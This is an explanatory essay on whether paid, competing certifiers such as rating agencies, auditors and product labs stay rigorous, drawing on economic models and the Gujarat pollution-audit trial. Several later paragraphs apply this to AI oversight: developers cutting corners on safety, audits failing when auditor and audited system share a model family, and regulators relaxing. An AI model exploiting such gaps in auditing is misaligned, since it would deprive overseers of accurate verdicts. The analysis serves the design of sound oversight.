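# Do competing private certifiers stay rigorous when the certified party pays? Evidence from finance, product labels and AI

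## How certification works when the certified party pays

A certifier is an outside body that examines a product, a company or a financial security and issues a verdict that other people rely on. Certifiers include credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, as well as the auditors who check company accounts, the laboratories that test toys and electrical goods, and the inspectors behind organic and sustainability labels. Certification is a large business. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, reports that Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety certifier that dates from 1894, tested almost 90,000 products in 2009 and authorized its mark on 20 billion items.

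In many of these trades, the firm being examined chooses the certifier and pays its fee. People in the bond market call this "issuer-pays" because the company or government that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it, but the term also fits a toy maker that pays a laboratory to test its toys. A long-standing worry is that a certifier that depends on a firm's fees has a motive to please that firm. Competition between certifiers could make this worse, since a displeased client can go elsewhere, but it could also help, since certification from a firm known to be lax is worth little.

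### Why buyers need a certifier

The economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show what happens when buyers cannot see quality. Suppose, for illustration, that good cars are worth $10,000, bad ones are worth $4,000, and half the cars are bad. A sensible buyer who cannot tell them apart offers the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price and leave the market. Buyers notice and lower their offers towards $4,000, until only the bad cars (the "lemons") are left. A trusted inspector prevents this by showing buyers which cars are good.

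A certifier helps honest sellers as much as buyers. Lenders want to know whether they will be repaid, as White (2013) notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, but a small bank or a private investor cannot study every borrower. Sound borrowers want lenders to be able to tell them from risky ones. Both sides gain from an accurate rating, so it is not odd in itself for the borrower to pay for one.

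The quality of a certificate is also hard to judge. Economists distinguish search goods, whose quality a buyer can see before purchase (a shirt), from experience goods, whose quality shows in use (a restaurant meal), and credence goods, whose quality may never become clear (a car repair). Barnett places certificates somewhere between experience and credence goods. A bad audit may come to light years later or not at all, and a company can collapse even after a careful one. The lemons problem can therefore arise among certifiers too. Careless certifiers have lower costs, so if nobody can tell their stamps from those of careful certifiers, the careful ones have little reason to stay careful.

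Regulators also rely on private certifiers. In the United States, private bodies check products including imported food, children's products, medical devices and telephones on behalf of federal agencies, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on how to run their programmes. The regulated firms generally hire and pay these bodies. The arrangement appeals to agencies because they have more and more firms and products to oversee, without matching growth in staff or money.

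### Four decisions inside "issuer-pays"

An "issuer-pays" arrangement usually combines four decisions: who chooses the certifier, who pays it, who sees an unfavourable verdict, and who bears the loss when the verdict is wrong. These decisions can be made separately, and each can bias a verdict by itself.

A hypothetical maker of electric heaters wants a laboratory's safety mark. At first, the maker controls nothing. A large retailer picks the laboratory, pays it and reads every result, and the laboratory compensates householders if a heater it passed catches fire. The examples that follow change one part of this arrangement at a time.

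Let the maker choose the laboratory while the retailer goes on paying. The laboratory now knows that a failed heater may cost it next year's work, and on a borderline result it has a reason to round up. The money is the retailer's, but the maker steers it. Ronen (2006), in *A proposed corporate governance reform*, describes company audits in much this way: auditors are supposed to serve the shareholders, but management engages them, and the risk of losing a long engagement keeps them compliant. (Ronen points to how rarely auditors qualify their opinions. That is suggestive at best, because auditors would also rarely do so if most accounts were sound.)

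If the maker pays but the retailer chooses the laboratory, a flat fee due whatever the result gives the laboratory little reason to be lenient. The incentive to be lenient returns if the fee depends on a pass, or if the maker can reward a lenient laboratory with other work, such as consulting on the next design. Having buyers pay doesn't make a certifier neutral either. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a think-tank defence of the issuer-pays model, points out that investors like a cautious rating when they buy a bond, because it lowers the price, and a slow downgrade once they own it.

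If the maker can withhold unfavourable results, a dangerous heater is more likely to be certified even when every laboratory is honest. Suppose a careful laboratory passes a dangerous heater by mistake one time in ten. A maker that tests the heater once has a 10% chance of a false pass. If it goes to five laboratories whose errors are independent and shows the retailer only the best result, the chance of at least one false pass rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

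Finally, suppose that householders, not the laboratory, bear the cost of fires. Careful testing costs the laboratory $2,000 more than a quick look and prevents $50,000 of damage on average. If the laboratory owes nothing for the damage, it saves $2,000 by skimping. If it had to cover even a twentieth of the damage, or $2,500, careful testing would be cheaper. A laboratory that isn't liable would have this incentive to skimp even if the maker had no influence over it.

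Keeping the four apart makes it easier to see what a reform would do. Ronen wants companies to buy insurance against misstatements in their accounts, with the insurer appointing and paying the auditor and compensating investors for losses. The company would still fund the audit indirectly, through its premium. But the insurer would both choose the auditor and bear the loss from a bad audit, so it would want the audit to be accurate. A company could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the losses resulting from its leniency.

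Critics of the rating agencies often propose random assignment, which removes only the issuer's choice of agency. A central body draws an agency from an approved list, and the agency earns a fixed fee. Mandel objects that an agency has no reason to do the work well if it gets the work regardless. This objection is fair against a pure lottery but weaker against one that drops poor performers from the list, although somebody then has to measure performance.

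### Shopping and catering

A firm that can choose among certifiers can benefit from the choice in two ways, which need different remedies. In certifier shopping, the firm approaches several certifiers and keeps the most favourable verdict, as the heater maker did with its five laboratories. In catering, a certifier loosens its own standard to win or keep clients, as the laboratory did when it rounded up a borderline result.

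Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, distinguish shopping from catering in bond ratings. Under pure shopping, each agency keeps to its standard and gives an unbiased opinion, and published ratings are too high only because issuers discard the low ones. Disclosure would then help a lot, because an investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies and published one rating could infer that the other two were lower. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, investors often could not know this, because the bank arranging a deal could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating unpublished.

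Disclosure does much less against catering, because every disclosed rating may already be too lenient. Catering can also start a race to the bottom, in which the stricter agency loses business and relaxes its standards to match its rival, giving the rival a reason to relax further. Griffin and colleagues add that shopping and catering overlap, because agencies feel pressure to cater only where issuers can shop.

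It is hard to tell from outside whether a certifier is lenient or is mostly hired by parties that expect to do well. In *Multiple ratings and credit standards*, Cantor and Packer examined corporate bond ratings from the end of 1993 and found that other agencies tended to give higher grades than the two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). The other agencies may have been more lenient. But issuers may also have asked a third agency for a rating only when they expected a good one, which would produce the same pattern even if that agency was strict.

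### One standard or several

It also matters whether certifiers compete over the standard itself or only over checking compliance with it. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) separates these two tasks and describes eight American programmes in which private bodies do the checking for a federal agency, including the Department of Agriculture's organic label and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Inspectors may compete on price, speed and expertise, but they all apply the same rules. They can be lax only in how they check, such as by skipping a visit or ignoring a reading, and a back-check (a repeat measurement by someone independent) can expose this.

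Competing rating agencies use different methods. For the complex mortgage-related securities that Griffin and colleagues studied, Moody's and S&P used different mathematical models and published different criteria for judging the same pool of loans. *The credit rating industry* (1994) found that ratings ranked borrowers accurately by their risk of default, but that the meaning of a given letter grade varied between agencies and over time. An agency's method can itself be lenient, which looks like an honest difference of opinion, and a check that follows the same method will confirm the agency's rating.

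Competition between standards can still be useful. Where nobody yet knows the right way to measure something, a single official method may be wrong, and White favours more competition among credit advisers partly because newcomers might bring better methods. But competition also makes it harder for outsiders to tell a better method from a more lenient one.

### How bond issuers came to pay

Investors originally paid for bond ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a manual of ratings for American railroad bonds and sold it to them. No law required anyone to consult it, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that the ratings affected bond yields and narrowed the information gap between traders. The firms that became S&P and Fitch had entered the business by the mid-1920s and also charged investors.

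S&P decided in 1968 to charge cities and other municipal borrowers for their ratings. White quotes a *New York Times* report from that year in which an S&P vice president, asked whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, "said not". For corporate bonds, Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). The four-year gap later gave researchers a natural experiment, because they could compare ratings from an agency that charged issuers with ratings from one that did not yet do so.

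White remarks that nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies switched. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors cheaply copy a friend's manual, so fewer of them needed to buy one. Financial History (2015) also treats this free-rider problem as central. An article in the magazine Regulation (2002) adds that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened bond buyers and made issuers more willing to pay to reassure them.

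White's other candidate explanation is regulation. Since 1936 American banks had been allowed to buy only bonds that the recognized rating manuals classed as investment grade, so an issuer that wanted banks as customers needed a rating. This explains why issuers would pay, but on its own it explains the timing poorly. The bank rule was more than thirty years old by 1970, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, wrote ratings into its own capital rules for securities firms only in 1975, after both agencies had switched to charging issuers. The photocopier fits the date better. The explanations are compatible, since the photocopier explains why agencies lost investors' fees and the others explain why issuers were willing to pay.

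The free-rider problem also makes returning to investor-pays ratings unattractive, since ratings are no harder to copy now than in 1970. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show in a theoretical model that investor-pays is efficient if it can overcome free-riding, but otherwise produces too little information.

### What might keep a paid certifier honest

Certifiers are tempted to be lenient because clients can leave, may buy other services from them, and can keep a bad verdict private. Barnett adds that investors also ask for less rigour during a boom. Four other forces push certifiers to be rigorous.

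Economists and lawyers have trusted reputation more than any other safeguard. A certifier's income depends on people believing its verdicts, so it should not risk decades of income to please one client. The rating agencies' record gave this argument some support for a while. White finds no noticeable case from the 1980s and 1990s of an agency giving in to an issuer, and the agencies were known for being tough. Then, in 2008, highly rated mortgage securities collapsed. Barnett argues that reputation falls short because trust takes years to build, so a newcomer cannot quickly replace an established certifier, and because users find it costly to switch. The incumbent can therefore let quality fall to the point where users would rather take a chance on another certifier. On this view, reputation sets a minimum level of quality, which may be well below what users think they are getting.

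The fourth decision in the heater example is liability, which makes the certifier pay for its errors. Ronen doubts that it deters auditors much, because a client who stands to gain enough from inflated accounts can pay a fee that covers the auditor's legal risk. Very heavy penalties may also lead auditors to report only what they can prove, leaving out useful judgement, or to quit the business.

Accreditation is approval of a certifier by a higher body, public or private, that can withdraw it. ACUS recommends that agencies also check certifiers' work, for example by auditing a sample of assessments each year or testing products bought off the shelf. Where the risks are high, it recommends that agencies consider making firms change certifiers after a set number of assessments. Without such checks, accreditation can do harm by keeping out competitors without disciplining the certifiers it admits.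 When the SEC created an official category of recognized rating agencies in 1975, it admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch immediately and only four more over the next 25 years, without publishing formal criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the number to the original three.

Informed buyers can discount a rating they distrust. Mandel cites research in which investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings, and calls the bias "partly self-correcting". This correction depends on buyers wanting an accurate rating. A bank that needs an investment-grade rating to satisfy its regulator may care more about having the rating than about its accuracy. A householder who distrusts a heater's certification cannot demand a higher yield, as a bond investor can.

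Developers of the most capable AI systems already negotiate the terms on which outside assessors examine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that assessors may soften their reports if they depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. If AI laws let developers choose and pay their own certifiers, will those certifiers be too lenient, as some rating agencies and auditors have been? Would reputation, liability, accreditation and informed buyers be enough to prevent this in such a new industry?

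## What economic models predict about paid and competing certifiers

In most economic models, whether reputation can keep a paid certifier honest comes down to one comparison. Suppose a client will pay only for a pass. A certifier that passes a product it should have failed earns the fee now. If somebody later exposes the false pass, the certifier loses the profit it would have made from future clients. Leniency therefore pays when

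fee > chance of exposure × future profit lost.

If a certifier earns a fee of 1 by being lenient and would lose 10 in future profit if exposed, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. The expected loss is 0.5 at a 5% chance of exposure and 2 at a 20% chance.

Competition can change the chance of exposure, the gain from a false pass and the future profit at stake. A rival might expose false passes, which favours honesty, but it also takes clients, which leaves the certifier with less to lose. Lower fees reduce the gain from a false pass, but they reduce future profit proportionally more. If the fee is 1 and careful testing costs 0.5 a job, the 10 at stake represents twenty future jobs at a profit of 0.5 each. If competition pushes the fee down to 0.75, the gain from a false pass falls by a quarter, while the future profit falls by half, to 5. The break-even chance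 of exposure rises from 10% to 15%, so a certifier facing a 12% chance of exposure no longer has a financial reason to be honest.

### When reputation is enough

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out this comparison in full. In each period, a new producer arrives with one item. Its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and equals what an informed buyer would pay for it. The producer knows the quality, but buyers learn it only after using the item. A certifier charges a fee p to measure the quality exactly and announce it, and each measurement costs the certifier c. The certifier can also take a bribe and announce top quality without measuring the item. If buyers discover one false certificate, they never believe that certifier again.

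If the certifier is honest and every producer with quality below 2p goes uncertified, the average uncertified item is worth p. A producer with quality of exactly 2p then earns p with or without certification, and any producer with higher quality gains by certifying. The certifier therefore sells to a share 1 − 2p of producers and makes an average profit of (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period.

Now the bribe. A producer with a worthless item gets p for it uncertified and 1 with a false top grade, so it will pay up to 1 − p for the false grade. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 unit due next period. Let λ be the share of a bribe that does the certifier any good (all of it for cash, less when the client has to disguise it as, say, a consulting contract). The certifier stays honest if

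λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c).

The left side is the bribe and the right side is all future honest profit. This is the same comparison as before, except that exposure is now certain.

Strausz uses this condition to show that the fee that best protects honesty is higher than the one a profit-seeking monopolist would choose. Raising the fee slightly above the monopoly level barely reduces future profit, and it shrinks the largest bribe because uncertified items sell for more. The effect is small, though. If inspection is free and bribes are fully effective, the monopoly fee is 0.25 and keeps the certifier honest when δ is at least 0.857. The best fee for honesty, about 0.29, lowers that requirement only to 0.854.

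Splitting the market has a much larger effect. If two certifiers each serve half the producers, each has half as much future profit to lose, but the bribe stays the same size. The requirement rises to about 0.92 at a fee of 0.29. Strausz concludes that price competition ends in monopoly. Certifiers undercut one another until they reach the lowest fee at which buyers would still believe them, and at that fee only a certifier with the whole market has enough future profit to lose. This result requires buyers to see the fee and distrust a certifier that charges too little. Bond buyers are poorly placed to do so. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) points out that American underwriters must disclose their commissions in the prospectus, and proposes a similar duty for rating agencies.

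The same logic explains why producers use outside certifiers. If ten long-lived producers take turns selling, each can make its own word credible only if δ is at least (2/3)^(1/10), or about 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten risks losing future income from all of them, but can collect only one bribe before buyers find out.

These requirements are easy to meet where work is frequent. With one job a month and interest at 5% a year, δ is about 0.996, so almost any busy certifier should be honest, and Strausz remarks that documented cases of capture are rare. But this prediction depends mostly on the assumption that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they discovered only one in a hundred, a certifier would need a δ above 0.998 to stay honest, and the one with monthly jobs would take the bribe. Documented cases would also be rare if most false certificates stayed hidden. Strausz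 acknowledges that imperfect detection requires a more complicated theory.

The model also casts doubt on some popular reforms. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States. Strausz warns that this may have made capture more likely, because honest auditors now have less future income to protect. But the law also made it harder to reward a lenient auditor with consulting work, which lowers λ, and we can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger. Barnett similarly argues that opening certification markets to new entrants can remove the "rent cushion", the extra profit that gives an established certifier a reason to invest in accuracy.

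Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find in *Rating the raters* that concern for its reputation is enough to discipline an agency that rates complex products only if a sufficiently large share of its income comes from other work. The agency loses that other income if its complex ratings go bad. Suppose the other income is worth 10 and a boom raises the fee for a complex deal from 1 to 3. The chance of exposure needed to deter the agency from inflating a rating then rises from 10% to 30%.

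In Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency that earns most of its income from complex products is lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation can therefore encourage leniency, because investors believe a trusted agency's inflated ratings and pay accordingly. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" system, in which issuers would deal with a central platform, and the platform rather than the issuer would choose the agency and pay it.

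### How honest certifiers can still mislead

Shopping for a certifier can mislead buyers even when every certifier is honest, as the example of the heater maker with five laboratories showed. If three laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe product, a client who tries all three and needs only one pass will get the product certified 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

The harm to buyers depends on what share of products are unsafe. Suppose half are unsafe and safe ones always pass. If each client visits one laboratory, about 9% of certified products are unsafe. If clients can try all three, about 21% are. A buyer who knows that clients can do this will assume 21% and pay less, while a trusting buyer will still assume 9%.

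This example depends on the laboratories making mistakes independently. If they share a method and all make the same mistakes, the client gains nothing by trying more of them, and the chance of a false pass stays at 10%. Shared mistakes also weaken the obvious remedy of requiring a product to pass all three laboratories. That rule would let through one in a thousand unsafe products if the laboratories' errors were independent, but one in ten if their errors were identical. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises this problem for AI audits, where the auditor's tools and the system under audit may come from the same family of models and fail in the same ways. Several such auditors may catch little more than one would.

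In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model an issuer that discloses the best of several unbiased estimates of an asset's value and then auctions the asset. The estimates nearly agree when the asset is simple, so the issuer gains little by shopping for ratings, but they differ more when it is complex, and the best may be far above the true value.

In a simple example, an asset is worth 100, and each agency's rating is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. With two agencies, the higher rating, which is the one disclosed, overstates the asset's value three times out of four. The disclosed rating averages 100.5 if the error is 1 and 105 if the error is 10. With a third agency and an error of 10, the average rises to 107.5, so more competition increases the bias here even though the agencies are as honest as before.

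Skreta and Veldkamp also use complexity to explain the timing of ratings inflation. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet they note that upgrades outnumbered downgrades until shortly before they wrote, which is hard to reconcile with decades of inflated ratings. They argue that issuers had little to gain from shopping for ratings until securities became complex enough for honest agencies to disagree. They also find that letting investors commission ratings would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for information.

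*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models issuers that shop for ratings and agencies that are willing to lie. An agency forms an opinion and offers the issuer a rating, and it earns its fee only if the issuer takes the rating. Real contracts had a somewhat similar structure. *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes one fee for an initial assessment and another for publishing the rating, with typical charges of $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million ten-year bond.

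Some investors in the model understand the agencies' incentives, and others take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating risks losing future profit if the investment fails. Inflating ratings is more attractive when many investors are trusting, because a good rating is then worth more to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it. It is also more attractive in a boom, when few investments fail and few false ratings are discovered. Adding a second agency can make the market less efficient, because it gives the issuer another rating to choose from.

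This can happen even when buyers are not naive, because some, such as regulated banks, may want a rating mainly to satisfy a regulator. Jeon and Lovo describe a "regulatory licence" view, which holds that ratings are valuable mainly for this reason. If only the licence matters, agencies have little to compete on except price and ease of passing. Lower prices alone could make ratings less informative. If issuers of better bonds are willing to pay more for a high grade, a high price keeps out issuers of weaker bonds, who could enter if a price war made the grade cheaper.

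Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* reaches a more favourable result. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay, but some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than who pays. Both their model and that of Bolton and colleagues allow issuers to hide bad news, so the two differ mainly on how well investors see through this.

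### Revealing little, and choosing the judge

A certifier can also be truthful but uninformative. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) models a certifier that commits in advance to a fee and a disclosure rule. He finds that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard.

In an extreme case, the certifier stamps every item whose seller pays. Buyers value the items at anywhere from $0 to $100, with all values equally likely, so a stamped item sells for the average, $50. Buyers assume that an unstamped item is worthless, so every seller will pay a fee just under $50. The certifier takes nearly all the value in the market and tells buyers nothing. If it announced exact values instead, its most profitable fee under Strausz's assumptions would be $25. Only half the sellers would pay that,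 so the certifier would earn an average of $12.50 an item.

Competition helps in this setting. A rival that announces exact values will attract the seller of a $90 item who would otherwise get $50 for it. As sellers of the best items leave, the average value of the remaining stamped items falls, which gives sellers of the next-best items a reason to leave too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure of quality. However, the certifiers in his model never lie, so they compete over how much to disclose and cannot attract clients by overstating quality.

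Pass marks are common. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard, while its compulsory EnergyGuide label gives expected energy use and cost. This fits Lizzeri's result but is weak evidence for it, because pass marks have other uses. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that vaguer verdicts can protect honesty by limiting the bribes a client would offer, since a client can't buy a top grade from a certifier that doesn't give one. Certification can still be useful when it gives buyers incomplete information. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose how good a product to make and find that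 a certifier raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how the owner of a technology chooses a certifier. The owner wants users to adopt the technology and can seek approval from standard-setting bodies that range from strict to friendly. Users know how friendly each body is, so the owner picks the friendliest one whose approval will still persuade them.

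Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and users will adopt a technology if they expect a quality of at least 70. Approval from a certifier that passes everything above 40 is just enough to persuade them, because the average quality it approves is 70. If the technology has other attractions and users would settle for 60, the owner can use a certifier with a pass mark of 20. A concession such as cheaper licensing has the same effect. Less attractive technologies therefore need stricter certifiers, while a lenient certifier may attract the more appealing ones. Pass and failure counts would be a poor measure of how strict a certifier is.

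Shopping for a certifier does limited harm here because users know each certifier's standard and won't adopt a product if the certifier that approved it is too friendly to the owner. If users didn't know these standards, the owner would choose the friendliest certifier.

### What would make private AI regulators vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market for AI. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe development. AI companies observe that choice and then decide whether to develop safely or to cut corners and move faster. The paper concentrates on a "dilemma zone", where society would prefer companies to be safe but the race to market pushes them to be unsafe.

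In their main example, a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does. Being careful costs the regulator 1 unit of profit. The government can spend 1.2 units per company on rewards, and the authors compare two ways of paying regulators. A "bounty" goes to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. The table gives the regulator's profit under each scheme.

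| Payment and type of regulator | Companies behave safely only under a careful regulator | Companies are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty, careful | −1 | −0.28 |
| Bounty, careless | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant, careful | 0.2 | −0.57 |
| Vigilant, careless | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave safely when they see a careful regulator. That regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover the cost of its good methods. Regulators learn to be careless, and companies go back to cutting corners. The vigilant payment rewards careful regulators for the unsafe behaviour they prevent. It has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, so 1.2 is enough and anything below 1 would not be.

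*Both eyes open* then simulates 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Under vigilant payments, many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone become careful. Once companies are reliably safe, some regulators relax, because a careless regulator also keeps its payment when there is no unsafe behaviour to miss. Unsafe behaviour can then return. The journal version (Bova 2024) reports that combining bounties with vigilant payments only makes the vigilant payments less effective. Cutting the number of regulators to about ten made no difference, but cutting the number of AI companies to about ten weakened the benefit. In practice, only a few companies build the most capable systems.

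Bova and colleagues note that a reputation system would act as a bounty, without being called one, if it rated auditors by how much unsafe behaviour they reported and high ratings brought in future work. It would also tempt auditors to exaggerate.

Private regulators do better than direct government regulation in the model, but this result depends heavily on which costs are counted. The government is assumed to have the same 60% detection rate and to always make the effort, so it deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, which the private market doesn't. The private market comes out ahead because its regulators give up where they can't deter, and in some of those cases the model counts society as better off when companies take risks. Overregulation matters much less when the model includes large harms to outsiders, for example a fifth of the benefit of getting new AI capabilities sooner.

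More important for paid certifiers, the model assigns each company a regulator, so a careful regulator can't lose clients to a careless one. The paper predicts that companies will pay more to regulators they expect to judge them favourably, and warns that these rewards could outweigh the government's payments, but it models neither effect. It does show that a government paying private regulators can make them careful if it can carry out back-checks that reveal what they missed.

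Later models replace the government payment with public trust. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators choose whether to enforce the rules or be lenient, and they benefit when users adopt an AI system. Users can base their trust on a regulator's public reputation. If they trusted every regulator equally, a lenient one would get the same benefit without the cost of enforcement. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who inform users and can act as watchdogs over regulators. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), government regulators act more often when failure would damage their reputation and less often as oversight becomes more expensive. Developers in these models don't choose their regulator either, so the results are more relevant to the value of informed users than to competition for clients.

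### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about buyers. In Strausz's model, buyers discover every false certificate and never trust the certifier again. In Lerner and Tirole's, users know exactly how much each certifier favours the party seeking certification. Under either assumption, a lenient certifier's certificates soon become worthless. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, some investors believe whatever rating they see, and on the regulatory licence view, investors may not care whether a rating is accurate. A certifier can then be lenient for a long time before it loses any business.

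The rest comes from what the certifiers compete over. If they are bound to tell the truth and compete on how much of it to disclose, as in Lizzeri's model, rivalry informs buyers. If they compete to have their verdict chosen by a client who can hide the others, rivalry gives the client more chances. Real certifiers may do both at once, and no theorem fixes the proportions. (Strausz fits neither description: competition in his model leaves one honest certifier, but only because buyers refuse to trust anyone cheaper.)

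Researchers can now verify by computer that a model's conclusions follow from its assumptions. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a model of AI governance based on audits, comes with proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, and marks which results still rest on an unproved hypothesis. But such checks cannot establish that a model's assumptions are true, for example that AI companies watch how careful their auditors are, or that buyers stop trusting a certifier after one false pass.

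A model's inputs also have to be measured separately. The break-even chance of exposure in the opening example is 10%, which is useful only to someone who knows the real chance. That is hard to learn from a certifier's own records, because an undetected false pass looks the same as a correct one, so somebody has to measure the product again.

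## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the auditor

The best evidence of this kind comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial there that randomly assigned factories to keep the ordinary audit, which the factory paid for, or to get a reformed one. Soon after private auditors reported on a factory's pollution, the researchers measured it again.

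### Gujarat's ordinary audits

Gujarat's factory audits began after farmers went to court in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the trial. The state's High Court ordered the most polluting kinds of factory to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

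The scheme's rules included many of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But the low prices suggested that many auditors were not taking all the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

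### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group kept the ordinary system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned each plant a random auditor, whom it had to use. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool they had raised, so the plant neither set the fee nor paid it. Staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

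In the first year, accurate and inaccurate auditors earned the same, though auditors may have feared losing future work. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy but kept the average at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and re-measured pollution under both systems.

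### Reported and re-measured pollution

The ordinary audits greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

Daily variation in pollution and advance notice of audits do not fully explain such a gap. An honest reading may not match one taken ten days later, but random variation would not push so many readings into one narrow band. Plants could run more cleanly on the day of an audit, but those in the reformed group also knew the dates, and the gap there was much smaller. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than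 properly measuring a very low one. If so, some auditors were making up readings rather than adjusting real ones.

Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 84% of readings at control plants were within the limit, but only about 56% were when re-measured. At the reformed plants, auditors reported about 67%, compared with about 62% when re-measured. The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

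Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the share of readings reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at reformed plants. Because the same firms reported differently when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work, the reform did not work merely by bringing in more honest firms.

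### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower at the plants with reformed audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction.

Most of the average improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They prefer the uncapped estimate because those plants had a history of violations, so the extreme readings were probably real.

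The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants probably had the strongest reason to clean up after an honest report, because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

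Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Which change made the difference

The trial can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every reformed plant got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to work poorly alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no back-checks could pocket the extra and keep inventing numbers. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

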